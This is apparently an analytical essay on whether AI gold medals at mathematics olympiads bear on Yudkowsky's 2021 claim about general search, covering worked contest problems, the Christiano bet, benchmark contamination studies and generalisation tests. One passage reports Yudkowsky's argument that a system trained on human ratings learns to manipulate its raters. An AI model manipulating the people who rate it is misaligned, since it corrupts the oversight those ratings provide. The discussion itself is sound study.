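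In Problem 3, two players called Liu Bang and Xiang Yu share a stick of length 1. Liu marks up to n points on it, and then Xiang marks up to n more. They cut the stick at every mark and take turns choosing pieces, with Liu first. The task is to find the largest share Liu can guarantee. If n is 1, Liu should mark the stick a third of the way along. Xiang can do no better than halve the longer part, and Liu takes two of the three equal pieces. In general, Liu should make each part twice as long as the one before, which guarantees a share of 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1).

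The hard part is showing that Xiang can always hold Liu to this share. In a common plan, Xiang takes the two longest pieces at each step and either halves the longer one or cuts it to match the other. This plan fails, even though each step looks sensible. Chen gives a stick in five parts for which all 32 ways of following it leave Liu too far ahead.

The plan that works for Xiang is to find two groups of parts with almost the same total length, lay them side by side and copy the cuts in each onto the other. Xiang then halves every part outside the two groups, so that nearly all the pieces come in equal pairs and each player takes one piece from each pair. Liu's n + 1 parts form 2ⁿ⁺¹ possible groups, counting the empty one, and all their totals lie between 0 and 1. Two of the totals must therefore be within 1 / (2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1) of each other, and this bound equals the lead that Liu can secure with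 the best marking.

Chen calls this last argument a standard use of the pigeonhole principle (if there are more pigeons than holes, two pigeons must share a hole). No technique in the solution is new. But a solver has to give up an attractive plan and think of comparing whole groups, a change of direction that the 2025 substitution problem did not require. Problem 6 of 2026 also contained a trap, because some of the IMO coordinators tried to prove a tidier and more general statement that turned out to be false.

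### Recombination as a search

A defender of the 2021 claim can accept all this and still count the choice of techniques as a search. With 100 techniques and six steps, there are 100⁶, or a trillion, possible sequences, and no model tries them all. Even at one token per sequence, Claude Opus 5's limit of 256,000 tokens would have covered only about one in four million of them. Something must have narrowed the choice, and the defender says it was general search.

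But good learned guesses could also narrow the search. Suppose a model picks the right next technique with probability p at each of the six steps, and finds out only at the end whether the proof works. It then needs 1/p⁶ attempts on average.

| Chance of the right guess at each step | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| 1% (a blind choice from 100) | 1 trillion |
| 10% | 1 million |
| 50% | 64 |
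| 90% | 1.9 |

When a model has a 90% chance of finding each step, it has almost nothing left to search. The 2025 substitution problem is probably close to this case. The steps of the stick problem vary more in difficulty. If a model has a 90% chance of finding each of five routine steps but a 1% chance of finding the idea of comparing groups, it needs about 170 attempts on average, and nearly all of the difficulty comes from that idea.

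In tests from 2025, retrying fixed failures on some problems but not on others. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5 scored above 67% on problems no harder than the easier IMO ones, and solved every one at least once in four attempts. Its failures on these problems look like slips that trying again fixes. Burnham also ran OpenAI's o4-mini 100 times on Problem 5 of the 2024 IMO, rated 35, and it never succeeded. After 100 failures, its chance of success on any one attempt is probably below 3%, and retrying doesn't help much if the model almost never produces the key step.

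The figure of a trillion is unreliable. It is too high because many sequences may lead to a proof, as the seven solutions in the 2024 marking guide suggest. It is also too low because applying a technique such as induction takes more than a single move. Chen notes that induction works for one half of the stick problem only if the solver first states a more general claim than the question asks for. That claim is not on any list of 100 techniques. Deciding what to prove is part of what Burnham calls abstraction, and learned patterns probably help least with this part.

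Litt described a continuum between applying a well-known technique and developing a new one, and said that a new technique is arguably 100 different things put together in some way. If so, a model that recombines well enough will eventually do what people call inventing, and the objection that it "only" recombines is much weaker. But Litt's views also give little support to the 2021 claim. He is sceptical that intelligence is search, because mathematicians seem to be good at mathematics in many different ways.

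Longer problems could help distinguish guessing from search. Suppose a solver has a probability p of guessing each step correctly. On a problem with k steps, it needs about 1/pᵏ attempts if it can't tell when it has gone wrong, but only about k/p guesses if it can judge each intermediate result and go back. With p at 50% and 20 steps, that is about a million attempts compared with about 40 guesses. Researchers could therefore build steadily longer problems that combine techniques a model knows separately in unfamiliar orders. If the model's success rate falls only slowly as the problems get longer, it is probably evaluating its steps as it goes. If its success also holds up when the combinations are unfamiliar, shallow patterns become a poor explanation.

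The models' written working also provides evidence. A model that relies on good guesses should go almost straight to a proof, whereas a searching model should abandon some routes and use what it learned from them. Cline checked the working of the eight models in its 2026 test for signs of web browsing, and someone could also check such records for dead ends. DeepSeek V4 Flash achieved a gold-level score in that test for 12 cents, so it can't have explored very many routes on the problems it solved. The working on Problems 3 and 6 from the models with full marks would be more informative, because the obvious plans for those problems fail.

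## The case that no mathematics problem can test the claim

In 2021, Yudkowsky allowed that theorem-proving might be an exception to his argument. If it is, a system with only shallow patterns might solve even very hard mathematics problems. No score on olympiad or research problems would then show whether solving hard problems requires general search.

### The shallow mind and the ABC conjecture

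Ngo asked whether Yudkowsky's model of intelligence ruled out an AI that made dramatic mathematical progress without killing everyone. Yudkowsky answered that it ruled out very little. He wanted a task that would let the first developers of a powerful AI stop others from building a dangerous one, and he would have been glad if proving a theorem could do that. So he imagined aliens who would trade a safe superintelligence for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture.

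The abc conjecture is about positive whole numbers with a + b = c and no common factor. The number r is the product of the different primes that divide a, b or c. Usually r is larger than c, but in 5 + 27 = 32 it is smaller, because r is 5 × 3 × 2 = 30. The conjecture is that large exceptions are rare, in the sense that for any exponent above 1, c is greater than r raised to that exponent in only finitely many cases. Shinichi Mochizuki announced a proof in 2012, but many number theorists did not accept it.

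Yudkowsky thought that, given the aliens' offer, people could plausibly succeed by building a shallow mind that memorized a huge number of proof patterns through self-play (learning from its own attempts), though he was not sure this would work. The mind would never abstract mathematics as deeply as humans do, but "sheer width of memory and sheer depth of search" might be enough. He described the theorem as only mildly out of human reach, so the exception may not extend to every theorem.

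This imagined prover searches a great deal, but only among proof steps, so its search is not general. Soares used "shallow" in the same way when he summarized the debate on 12 September. He counted AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, as shallow even though it looks ahead through many positions before each move.

Ngo instead meant a system that understood mathematics more deeply than humans but perhaps understood nothing else. Yudkowsky agreed that a superhuman formal prover need not be agentic, though he allowed that reality might turn out otherwise ("lolnope"). The ABC example matters more here than that concession, because it concerns whether a prover needs deep patterns at all, rather than whether it would have goals in the world.

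In the invented example used earlier, a reasoning model solved a hard, unseen problem and a plain model failed. The likelihood ratio was 4 because the plain model was bound to struggle if the claim was true. But if shallow patterns can be enough in mathematics even when the claim is true, the probability of this result is 0.10 whether the claim is true or false, so the result isn't evidence either way. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that this exception applies should average 0.40 and 0.10 to get the probability of the result if the claim is true. The ratio is then 2.5, which raises a 50% belief in the claim to 71%. If the chance is 90%, the belief rises only to 57%. A given chance that the exception applies weakens the evidence about as much as the same chance of contamination.

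### Why science looked harder

Ngo then proposed scientific problems as a more useful task than theorems, and Yudkowsky asked him to guess why that would be much more problematic. Ngo guessed that people have to understand and judge a scientific solution, whereas a machine can check a proof. Yudkowsky agreed that this was one factor. He explained the danger more fully in February 2022, in the last part of his discussion with Shah. People's ratings contain systematic errors, so a system that learns exactly what earns a high rating also learns that manipulating the raters earns high ratings.

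Another factor was that science involves forming hypotheses about the real world, so the system has to model the world. Often it must also plan experiments, which means looking for a setup whose outcome depends on which hypothesis is true. That is a search for starting conditions with particular causal effects, so it counts as consequentialist cognition in his sense.

Ngo thought these differences were matters of degree. Some physics equations are barely distinguishable from mathematics problems, and a file of particle collider results is very different from what a body sees and hears. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He thought a system that only analysed data it hadn't collected might be less dangerous than one that ran experiments, though more dangerous than a mathematician. But he cared less about the amount of causal reasoning than about the machinery needed to do any of it. He said that asking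 the 16th century for one mRNA vaccine is not very different from asking for a hundred million.

An olympiad proof in ordinary language falls between mathematics and science as he described them. People have to read and judge it, but it requires no hypothesis about the physical world and no experiment. Programming contests are slightly closer to experiments, because a system that can run its own code can choose inputs to expose mistakes.

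### Reasons to read the exception narrowly

Yudkowsky also made remarks in the same conversation that support the opposite view. He called human mathematics "very much about goals", and he thought that even a mathematician more like GPT-3 inside would need an outer framework like AlphaZero's to direct its search. So even in the exceptional case, he did not expect memorized patterns to be enough.

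He compared related abilities to driving red and blue cars. A system trained to drive red cars very well can also drive blue ones, because the tasks have so much in common. He suspected that mathematics and science might be related in this way. Scientists infer the hidden causes of what they observe, and he thought that humans do something similar in mathematics, perhaps unavoidably. If so, training a system to do mathematics would also teach it to do science.

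Arithmetic was also his example of what he called coherence. A long chain of correct reasoning about numbers branches and rejoins but still ends in a true statement about numbers, even though nothing in a person's head checks each step against every number. He thought good plans work for a similar reason: their parts fit together instead of undoing one another.

These remarks are compatible with the ABC example, since they describe how humans do mathematics and the example describes another way that might work. But they suggest a better test than a mathematics score: researchers could train a model further on mathematics alone and measure whether it also gets better at choosing experiments. If it does, the training has probably strengthened something that the two tasks share. If only its mathematics improves, the patterns it learned are more likely to be shallow. The contest results can't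 serve as this test, because the companies trained their models on many kinds of task.

### Formal provers and reasoning models

The ABC example describes a formal prover trained on mathematics. AlphaProof, which won silver in 2024, fits that description well, but the models that won gold do not.

| | Prover imagined in 2021 | AlphaProof | Reasoning models with gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Machine-readable | Written in Lean | Written in ordinary language |
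| Main practice | Self-play on proofs | Reinforcement learning on formal problems | Text of every kind, then reinforcement learning |
| What directs the search | An outer program | An outer program | Mostly the model's own working |
| Range | Mathematics | Mathematics | Mathematics, programming and much else |

The choice of language matters because a formal checker can make up for poor judgment. Suppose a shallow prover writes a correct proof once in 1,000 tries. If it makes 10,000 tries and Lean checks each one, it is almost certain to find a correct proof. Without Lean, it must choose from the 10,000 drafts itself, and only about ten are correct. If it accepts all the correct proofs but also one in 100 of the faulty ones, it accepts about 100 faulty drafts, so a proof picked at random from those it accepts is correct only about 9% of the time. To do well in ordinary language, a model has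 to be much better at finding proofs or at judging them.

OpenAI's model seems to have had some of this judgment. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Alexander Wei as saying the model could tell it had no correct solution to Problem 6. His colleague Noam Brown said the IMO had invited the company to enter a formal version of the contest in Lean. OpenAI declined because it was working on general reasoning in ordinary language.

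A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* still thought the medal was weak evidence of general intelligence. They argued that specialized systems such as AlphaProof had already done well on olympiad problems, so general intelligence can't be necessary for much of the exam, and that training tends to find shallow solutions where they exist. The commenter also suggested that training might have built something like a theorem-checker into the model. If so, the scheme from the ABC example could run inside a language model, and the exception would apply after all.

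The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus noted in *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?* that neither company had described its system in enough detail for outsiders to settle this.

In November 2021, Shah and Yudkowsky discussed a system much closer to today's models, a future "GPT-5" trained on text and then by reinforcement learning on human judgments. Yudkowsky doubted it would ever find the deep patterns. He thought humans had reached them in stages, through spatial reasoning and toolmaking, and he saw no comparable path for a stack of transformer layers learning from text. He sketched a future in which people never got GPT-4's successors to design interesting new things by having them write out their reasoning. Shah thought a system trained this way would eventually find the deep patterns.

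This forecast was about science and engineering, so it leaves open whether an olympiad proof needs deep patterns. Yudkowsky added that fairly small changes to the architecture might change his answer, and reasoning models may count as such a change. In September he had noted that nobody could simply run GPT-3 at a greater search depth, as they could with DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero. A reasoning model can keep writing and rereading its working for hours, which supplies much of what GPT-3 lacked. So the exception probably covers AlphaProof, but there is no good reason to assume it covers reasoning models.

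### The bet with Christiano

Two months after the ABC conversation, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had been at the 2008 olympiad, made opposing forecasts about the IMO. Christiano (2022) recorded them in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. He put the probability that an AI would be able to win gold at any of the olympiads from 2022 to 2025 at under 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at over 16%. Christiano also gave under 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem in one of those years. He defined the hardest problem as Problem 6, or Problem 3 for certain combinations of subjects.

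Yudkowsky and Christiano were betting their credit as forecasters, which Christiano measured in bits. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit, because he had given that outcome twice the probability Christiano had. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(0.92 / 0.84), or about an eighth of a bit.

The 2025 medals settled the question in Yudkowsky's favor. A prediction market on it resolved to yes, and according to a later comment on the post, Christiano confirmed the result. Mowshowitz thought the outcome was less clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither gold-medal model did.

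Christiano wrote beforehand that a gold would raise his probability of AI that transforms the world by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. But he did not think it would bear much on "deep facts about intelligence", because he believed he and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems. He thought the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

Another commenter, who had served on the jury of a harder contest, the Romanian Master of Mathematics, also urged caution because some exams contain many problems that suit machines. The commenter estimated that a dedicated program might score 35 points on the 2015 IMO without coming close to solving Problem 6, a combinatorics problem. At the 2025 IMO, the two gold-medal models scored 35 points and did not solve Problem 6, although their makers described them as general.

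Christiano's reason has weakened since 2022. He wrote the post in response to an OpenAI system that proved theorems formally, but the winning models wrote their proofs in ordinary language. Agreement about methods makes a result uninformative only if one of the expected methods produces it. If neither man expected a general language model to win by writing proofs in ordinary language, both could have learned something about intelligence from the medal that the bet was not designed to measure.

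### Could any result count against the claim?

Critics can fairly object that nobody can test a claim whose defenders make an exception for every test that AI passes. When Ngo said that AI already outperformed humans at quite a few tasks without general search, Yudkowsky agreed. Ngo then asked what separated an AI that plays chess from one that colonises galaxies. Yudkowsky had no simple answer, though he pointed to the ability to learn new domains. He also admitted that he could not have predicted in 2008 that AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, would succeed before AI reached human-level general intelligence. He kept the argument even after chess and protein folding both turned out not to need general search.

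In mathematics, though, Yudkowsky stated the exception almost four years before the first gold medals, so he can't have invented it to explain them away. But anyone who relies on the exception can't also count the medals as support for the claim. A person's present confidence must equal the average of what it would be after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. So if failure at the olympiad would have left that confidence unchanged, success must too.

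Yudkowsky rejected Ngo's request for impressive advance predictions, comparing it to asking Newton for some valuable object that calculus had produced, as if calculus were a kind of alchemy. He thought the proper question was how people know that some real thing resembles the abstraction. Ngo replied that he first had to know whether the abstraction made sense, and compared it with George Soros's theory of reflexivity, which he considered too loosely defined to make robust predictions. He wanted predictions for the same reason people ask each other to bet, which is to distinguish a crisp idea from an evocative metaphor. Yudkowsky's comparison is a good defence of the definition of search, but the 2021 claim also covers what hard problems require and what training will find first. Evidence can count against those parts of the claim because they are about the world.

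Yudkowsky named one such result in 2021. In a discussion with Ngo about designing self-assembling nanomachines, he said that people might do this safely with a successor to AlphaFold if it posed no challenge different in kind from protein folding, but he didn't think they could. Soares likewise predicted that shallow systems would not be enough to save or destroy the world, though he admitted that GPT had already surprised him. A narrow program that designed working nanomachines would therefore be strong evidence against the claim.

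The bet included nothing comparable for mathematics. Christiano reports that he and Yudkowsky also looked for an outcome that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that Christiano too could make a surprising prediction, but they found no clear disagreement that would be settled in time. A defender of the claim could still name such an outcome now, using the check for shallowness that Ngo accepted in 2021. For example, the defender could predict that no model that fails on slightly altered versions of problems it has solved will carry out months of successful experimental research in an unfamiliar field. A model that did both would refute the claim in that form.

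## Had the models already seen the problems?

The argument for testing models on contest problems assumes that a problem new to the students is also new to the model. Researchers have checked this in several ways and found much more evidence that models had already seen the problems in old benchmarks than those in new exams.

### One problem, four forms of contamination

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a qualifying exam for the USAMO. It has 30 problems a year, split between two papers, and every answer is a whole number. *MathArena* used an AI research tool to look for earlier versions of the 2025 problems and found eight of them online in a similar form. One was the first problem of the year, which closely matches a question on the website Quora. In paraphrase:

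| AIME 2025, Problem 1 | Question on Quora |
|---|---|
| In some bases b above 9, the number written as 17 divides the number written as 97. Find the sum of these bases. | In which bases b does b + 7 divide 9b + 7 without a remainder? |

In base b, 17 means b + 7 and 97 means 9b + 7, so the two questions differ only in the notation, the limit on b and the final sum. Because 9b + 7 equals 9(b + 7) − 56, it is divisible by b + 7 only when 56 is. The bases above 9 that work are 21 and 49, so the answer is their sum, 70.

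Training data could help a model with this problem in four ways.

| Form | What the training data contains | What a correct answer still shows |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The exam problem and its answer | Memory |
| Reworded or translated copy | The Quora question, or the exam problem in Chinese | Memory, and recognising a question in other words |
| Close variant | For which n does n + 2 divide 3(n + 3)(n² + 9)? | Carrying a method over to new expressions |
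| General theorem | The remainder theorem | Seeing that the theorem applies, and using it |

The variant comes from the same year's AIME. The remainder theorem applies to both problems. Dividing a polynomial in n by n + c leaves a remainder equal to the polynomial's value at n = −c. For the variant, that value is 3 × 1 × 13 = 39, so n + 2 must divide 39.

A learner with only shallow patterns should manage the first three forms. A general theorem is harder to classify. Any trained student would think of the remainder theorem here, but connecting the 2025 USAMO problem about roads to Gabriel graphs requires picking one obscure idea out of thousands, which is closer to search.

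### Searching the training data

The most direct check is to search the training data. The leading companies keep theirs secret, so *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a smaller model whose developers publish all of it. The researchers converted each passage into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for passages with similar meanings, and picked out the passages closest to each test problem. A language model then judged whether learning to solve the problem in a passage would be enough to solve the test problem. More general problems could therefore count as matches, as well as reworded copies.

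They found at least one such passage for 76% of the Codeforces problems they checked, and more often for the easier ones. The filters that developers use to remove test problems mostly look for matching strings of text. All the filters combined removed only 11% of the matching Codeforces pairs.

The 76% may be too low, because the search covered only 1% of the text from the main stage of training. It may also be too high, because the judge checked 100 or more passages per problem, and wrongly accepting just one in 100 would produce a false match for 63% of problems. In a hand-checked sample, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5%, so the researchers had a stronger model recheck the matches.

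Spiesberger and colleagues also measured how much such passages help. They trained three small models on data that included reworded versions of half the puzzles in a reasoning test called MuSR, at about the rate they had estimated for real training data. Accuracy on the other half of the puzzles rose by 10 to 11 percentage points compared with clean training. In most of the experiments the models got no better at a different set of mystery puzzles, although Olmo 3 scored close to chance on those. They call this shallow generalization, which is very close to what Yudkowsky meant by shallow patterns. In programming, the gains extended further than expected. Training on reworded versions of simple Python exercises also raised Olmo 3's score on a separate set of exercises from 55% to 67%.

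### Scores before and after a cutoff

Researchers who can't see a model's training data can compare its scores on problems from before and after its cutoff, the date when that data ends. The method became well known through early tests of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, on Codeforces problems. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a "cliff like decline" on medium and hard problems newer than GPT-4's training data.

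GPT-4o, its successor, showed a similar drop. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) reports that GPT-4o solved 52.0% of older Java programming tasks but 32.8% of those from after its training cutoff. Its scores in OCaml and Haskell, which are much rarer online, were low on both older and newer tasks and did not fall. If the newer tasks had been harder, those scores should probably have dropped too, though they had less room to fall.

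The effect is smaller for reasoning models writing olympiad proofs. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares three of them on proofs marked out of 7. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.01 points higher on problems from before its cutoff than on later ones, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.44 higher and DeepSeek-R1 0.40. All three did better on older IMO problems, but for some other olympiads the results were mixed or scores were higher on newer problems.

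Models can score worse on newer problems because those problems are harder, which can look the same as contamination. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) reports that over a run of recent programming contests, the rating of OpenAI's o4-mini-high fell from above 2300 to around 1900, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by nearly 600 points. One explanation it offers is that the setters had begun choosing problems that exploit the models' weaknesses, to stop contestants from using the models to cheat.

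*QEDBENCH* (2026) avoids the problem of dates by comparing university-level proof problems that have solutions online with ones that don't. Five models passed only about one percentage point more often on the 88 problems with online solutions than on the 126 without. With so few problems, the comparison could have missed a real advantage of a few points, but not a gap as large as GPT-4o's.

### Finishing a half-written question

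A model that has memorized a problem may be able to complete it from the opening words. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tried this on Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. Their main test was MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from a widely copied collection of American school contest questions. For instance, they gave a model the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", and it completed the question, about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and gave the right answer, 7.

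Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases. It also answered 53.6% of these unfinished problems correctly, which is hard to explain by reasoning. The corresponding figures for Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model of about the same size, were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems published after Qwen2.5, the Qwen model completed none word for word and answered 2% correctly. It completed 20% of the 2024 AIME problems exactly, but none of the 2025 ones.

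Anand (2026), in *How Much Is Left Matters*, audited the test on seven models. When shown 80% of each problem, the models exactly completed 6.2% of the AIME 2026 problems, which they can't have memorized because the problems came out after all seven models. Often only a stock phrase such as "Find m + n" was left to complete. There were no such false alarms when the models saw 60% or less, so the main result for Qwen2.5 holds up.

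Anand also found that the test misses contamination. DeepSeek built two models by further training versions of Qwen2.5-Math. These models completed almost nothing that other models could not, even though Wu and colleagues had found that the version used to build the larger one recited half the benchmark. A model can apparently lose the ability to recite a problem while keeping some of the benefit of having seen it. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that a model has not seen the problems.

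Prior exposure to the problems matters for any comparison between a plain model and a reasoning model. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning with random rewards, and its MATH-500 score still rose. On freshly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards produced steady gains. *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination* (2026) reports a similar effect in small models that had seen test problems early in training. The advantage this gave them faded as training went on, then returned after the final stage, when it exceeded two percentage points in nearly every case. If a reasoning model solves an old problem that a plain model fails, the extra training may only have made a stored answer easier to retrieve.

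### Changing the question

Researchers can also alter an old problem so that the remembered answer is wrong. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems from the same collection and wrote two new versions of each. The original method still solves the simple version, while the hard version looks almost the same but needs a different method. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the 18 models they tested.

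| Model | Original | Simple change | Hard change |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

MetaMath-13B, a small model specialized in mathematics, lost most of its score after a simple change, as expected of a model that remembers answers. The two reasoning models, o1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, lost almost nothing, so they were not reciting answers.

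They did lose 14 to 16 points on the hard versions, partly because those problems are harder. But some errors came from applying the old method where it no longer works. In one original problem, three of the ten people at a round table are chosen at random, and the chance that they sit next to each other is 1/12. In the hard version, the three are also given a speaking order and the second speaker must sit between the other two, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this wrong in half of 20 attempts, sometimes by reducing the question to the original and answering 1/12. Huang and colleagues examined 20 of o1-mini's errors on problems it could solve in an easier version, and estimated that 40% were of this kind. o1-mini's errors on such problems covered about a fifth of all the problems, so misapplying the old method lowered its score by roughly eight points.

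Studies of olympiad problems give similar evidence. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) rewrote 400 problems for Google DeepMind, and every model they tested did worse on the new versions. But some of the rewrites added irrelevant details, which would make a problem harder for anyone. *MathAdv* (2026) tested theorem-proving systems on original problems and on versions that experts rewrote by hand without changing the mathematics. Most systems solved the original but failed the rewrite more often than the reverse.

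The strongest recent models differ more on scrambled problems than their scores on ordinary exams suggest. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) scrambles the text of AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 in 13 ways. On average, GPT-5.4's score fell by 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%, but Claude 4.6 Opus's fell by 52%. A drop that large in such a capable model probably comes more from trouble reading odd formats than from memorization. A small drop doesn't prove that a model hadn't seen the problems, because a model that can unscramble the text may then remember the problem.

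### Using new exams

*MathArena* avoids most of these difficulties by testing models within hours or days of a new contest. It averages four attempts at each problem in contests that ask for a final answer, and puts a warning on any model released after the contest.

They also used the new exams to measure contamination in the old ones. They compared each model's scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME with the scores of students at the same percentile in each year, which allows for one exam being harder than the other. Most models did 10 to 20 points better on the 2024 exam than expected from their 2025 results. QwQ-Preview-32B, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, did nearly 60 points better. The gap was much smaller for HMMT, a less famous student tournament that developers are less likely to include in training data.

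The newest models still score highly on new exams. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a follow-up to MathArena, GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both the AIME and HMMT of February 2026 and 98% on the USAMO of March 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, after all three exams, so these results alone don't rule out contamination, but the older GPT-5.4 had already scored 95% on the USAMO.

The 2026 IMO gives cleaner evidence. *AutoFyn Technical Report* (2026) describes a test of five models whose training data all ended before the problems came out. Claude Fable 5 solved all six problems under a marking scheme that gave no points to proofs missing an essential step. The weaker models failed Problem 3, about cutting a stick, in all 18 of their runs. If a solution to a near-copy had been easy to find online, at least one of these models would probably have reproduced it.

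### What a new exam shares with old ones

The date of an exam guarantees only that its exact text is new. The techniques needed to solve it have to be older, because setters want problems students can solve in a few hours with what they learned in training. Past exams, textbooks and forums are full of worked examples of those techniques.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes between having seen the test problems themselves and "task contamination", which is having seen many problems of the same type. A model that has seen three school word problems may have to reason through the fourth, but one that has seen 10,000 may solve the next by something like muscle memory. The MuSR experiment shows that this can happen, because the models improved on reworded puzzles they had never seen.

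In 2021, Yudkowsky and Ngo expected a shallow learner to fail on problems "mildly outside the dataset". The more practice problems a model has seen, the fewer new problems are even that far outside it, so its score is a weaker test of their claim.

### How much contamination can explain

Contamination probably adds 10 to 20 points to most 2025 models' scores on the 2024 AIME, and more to a few models' scores. MATH-500 scores are even worse evidence, at least for Qwen2.5.

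Memorization explains much less of the results on new exams. OpenAI's o1, which came out before the 2025 AIME, averaged 24.5 correct answers out of 30 in MathArena's test. Even if it solved all eight problems with near-copies online purely from memory, it would still have solved 16.5 of the other 22, or 75%. Having the near-copies in the training data was also not enough to solve those eight problems. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, probably trained on several of the same web pages, but it averaged only 3.5 correct answers on the whole exam.

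The rise in USAMO scores is even harder to attribute to leaked problems. The best model released before the 2025 exam scored under 5% on it, while GPT-5.4 scored 95% on the 2026 exam. Decades of olympiad problems were already online in 2025, so the number of near-copies online can't have grown enough in a year to explain the difference.

The supply of practice problems may have grown enormously, though. Spiesberger and colleagues note that developers now often deliberately generate reworded versions of existing material. A company could train a model on millions of invented olympiad problems that never appear on the web, and some might by chance resemble next year's exam. Outsiders can't search for these problems, and testing a model on the day of the contest doesn't rule out that it trained on similar ones.

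## Can models go beyond the techniques they have learned?

Outsiders can't list everything a leading model has practised on, but researchers can choose what to teach a small model and then test it on something slightly different. They can also test models on problems sorted by the kind of thinking a solution needs, or ask a model to invent a method it could not have read about. Models have failed all three kinds of test, and how a failure bears on the 2021 claim depends on its cause.

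Suppose a model can't find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. If it lacks a fact, such as how to factor them, a hint should fix the failure. If it knows enough but chooses its steps badly or loses track, its search is weak, and more attempts should help. If it repeats one learned procedure whether or not it fits, it may not be searching at all, which is roughly how Yudkowsky and Ngo expected a shallow learner to fail.

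### Teaching one skill and testing another

*OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses 40 templates to generate problems at about the level of the AIME. It tests three ways of going beyond training problems, based on the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's account of creativity.

| Kind of generalisation | Training problem | Test problem |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory: a harder case of a known skill | Count the rectangles whose sides lie on the sides or diagonals of a regular octagon | Do the same for a regular 12-sided polygon |
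| Compositional: two known skills together | Find the highest common factor of 21385 and 2961; separately, find the roots of a cubic polynomial | Find the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 |
| Transformative: a new strategy | Count the five-letter words that use at most three c's, two a's and two t's | Count the n-letter words that use each of a, b and c at most n − 1 times |

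The two polynomials factor into (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and (x² + 1)(x² − 4), so the answer is x² + 1. In the last row, the model learns from the training problem to go through the cases with three c's, two c's and one c. For general n there are too many cases, but of the 3ⁿ possible words, only the three that repeat a single letter n times break the rule, so the answer is 3ⁿ − 3.

Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 1,000 problems for each kind of test. Training often improved its accuracy on harder problems that required the same skill. On logic puzzles, it started at 30% and gained 61 percentage points at the difficulty levels it was trained on and 53 at higher ones. In geometry, it gained 31 points at the trained levels but only 8 at higher ones. On highest common factor problems, its accuracy at the fifth level stayed at 3% even after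 training on the four levels below.

Training helped less with combining skills. The trained model often scored above 69% on each skill separately, but in most settings it gained little or nothing on problems that needed two skills. Practice on common factors and polynomial roots did not improve its scores on problems that combined them. Scores on the two best pairings rose by 7.5 and 15 points.

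On problems that needed a new strategy, the model's score usually stayed near zero. The exception was a set of problems about the rank of a matrix (the number of its linearly independent rows). Before the extra training, the model solved 70% of the problems designed to need a new strategy. Training on the familiar kind then lowered that score by 30 points.

The matrix result is the best evidence here that search is missing. The model had been solving most of these problems, so it clearly had the knowledge, and practice on one method apparently made it apply that method where it didn't fit. Other failures are harder to interpret. One test problem is to solve x⁵ + 10x³ + 20x − 4 = 0. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns this into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is a quadratic equation in t⁵. A solver who has never seen this substitution is unlikely to think of it, so the model may have failed only because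 it didn't know the trick.

The experiment also controls only the last stage of training. Qwen2.5 had already been trained on a great deal of competition mathematics, so strategies missing from the 1,000 practice problems may not have been new to the model. The results suggest that narrow training on only 1,000 problems doesn't produce general search, but the much larger and more varied training behind the gold-medal models might.

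Sun and colleagues also tested four larger reasoning models without training them further: OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All four scored near full marks on the smallest problems, but their scores fell towards zero as the problems grew. On problems about distributing letters among containers, allowing up to 32 attempts brought success close to 100% at low difficulty levels, but no attempt succeeded at the sixth level. A standard program would need to track only 36 intermediate results to solve the paper's example of this problem.

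Missing knowledge can't explain much of this, because the methods are standard. DeepSeek-R1's written working suggests weak search and poor follow-through. When it got the rank of a matrix wrong, calculation made up about 65% of its working for small matrices but less than 40% for the largest, where guesses about the answer took up more of it. At the easiest level, about 38% of the wrong answers came after the model had reached the right answer and then replaced it. Search depends on evaluating results, and these models sometimes evaluated their own results badly.

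### Knowledge, logic and observation

In *LiveCodeBench Pro*, olympiad medallists labelled 584 programming problems by what a person would need to find each one easy.

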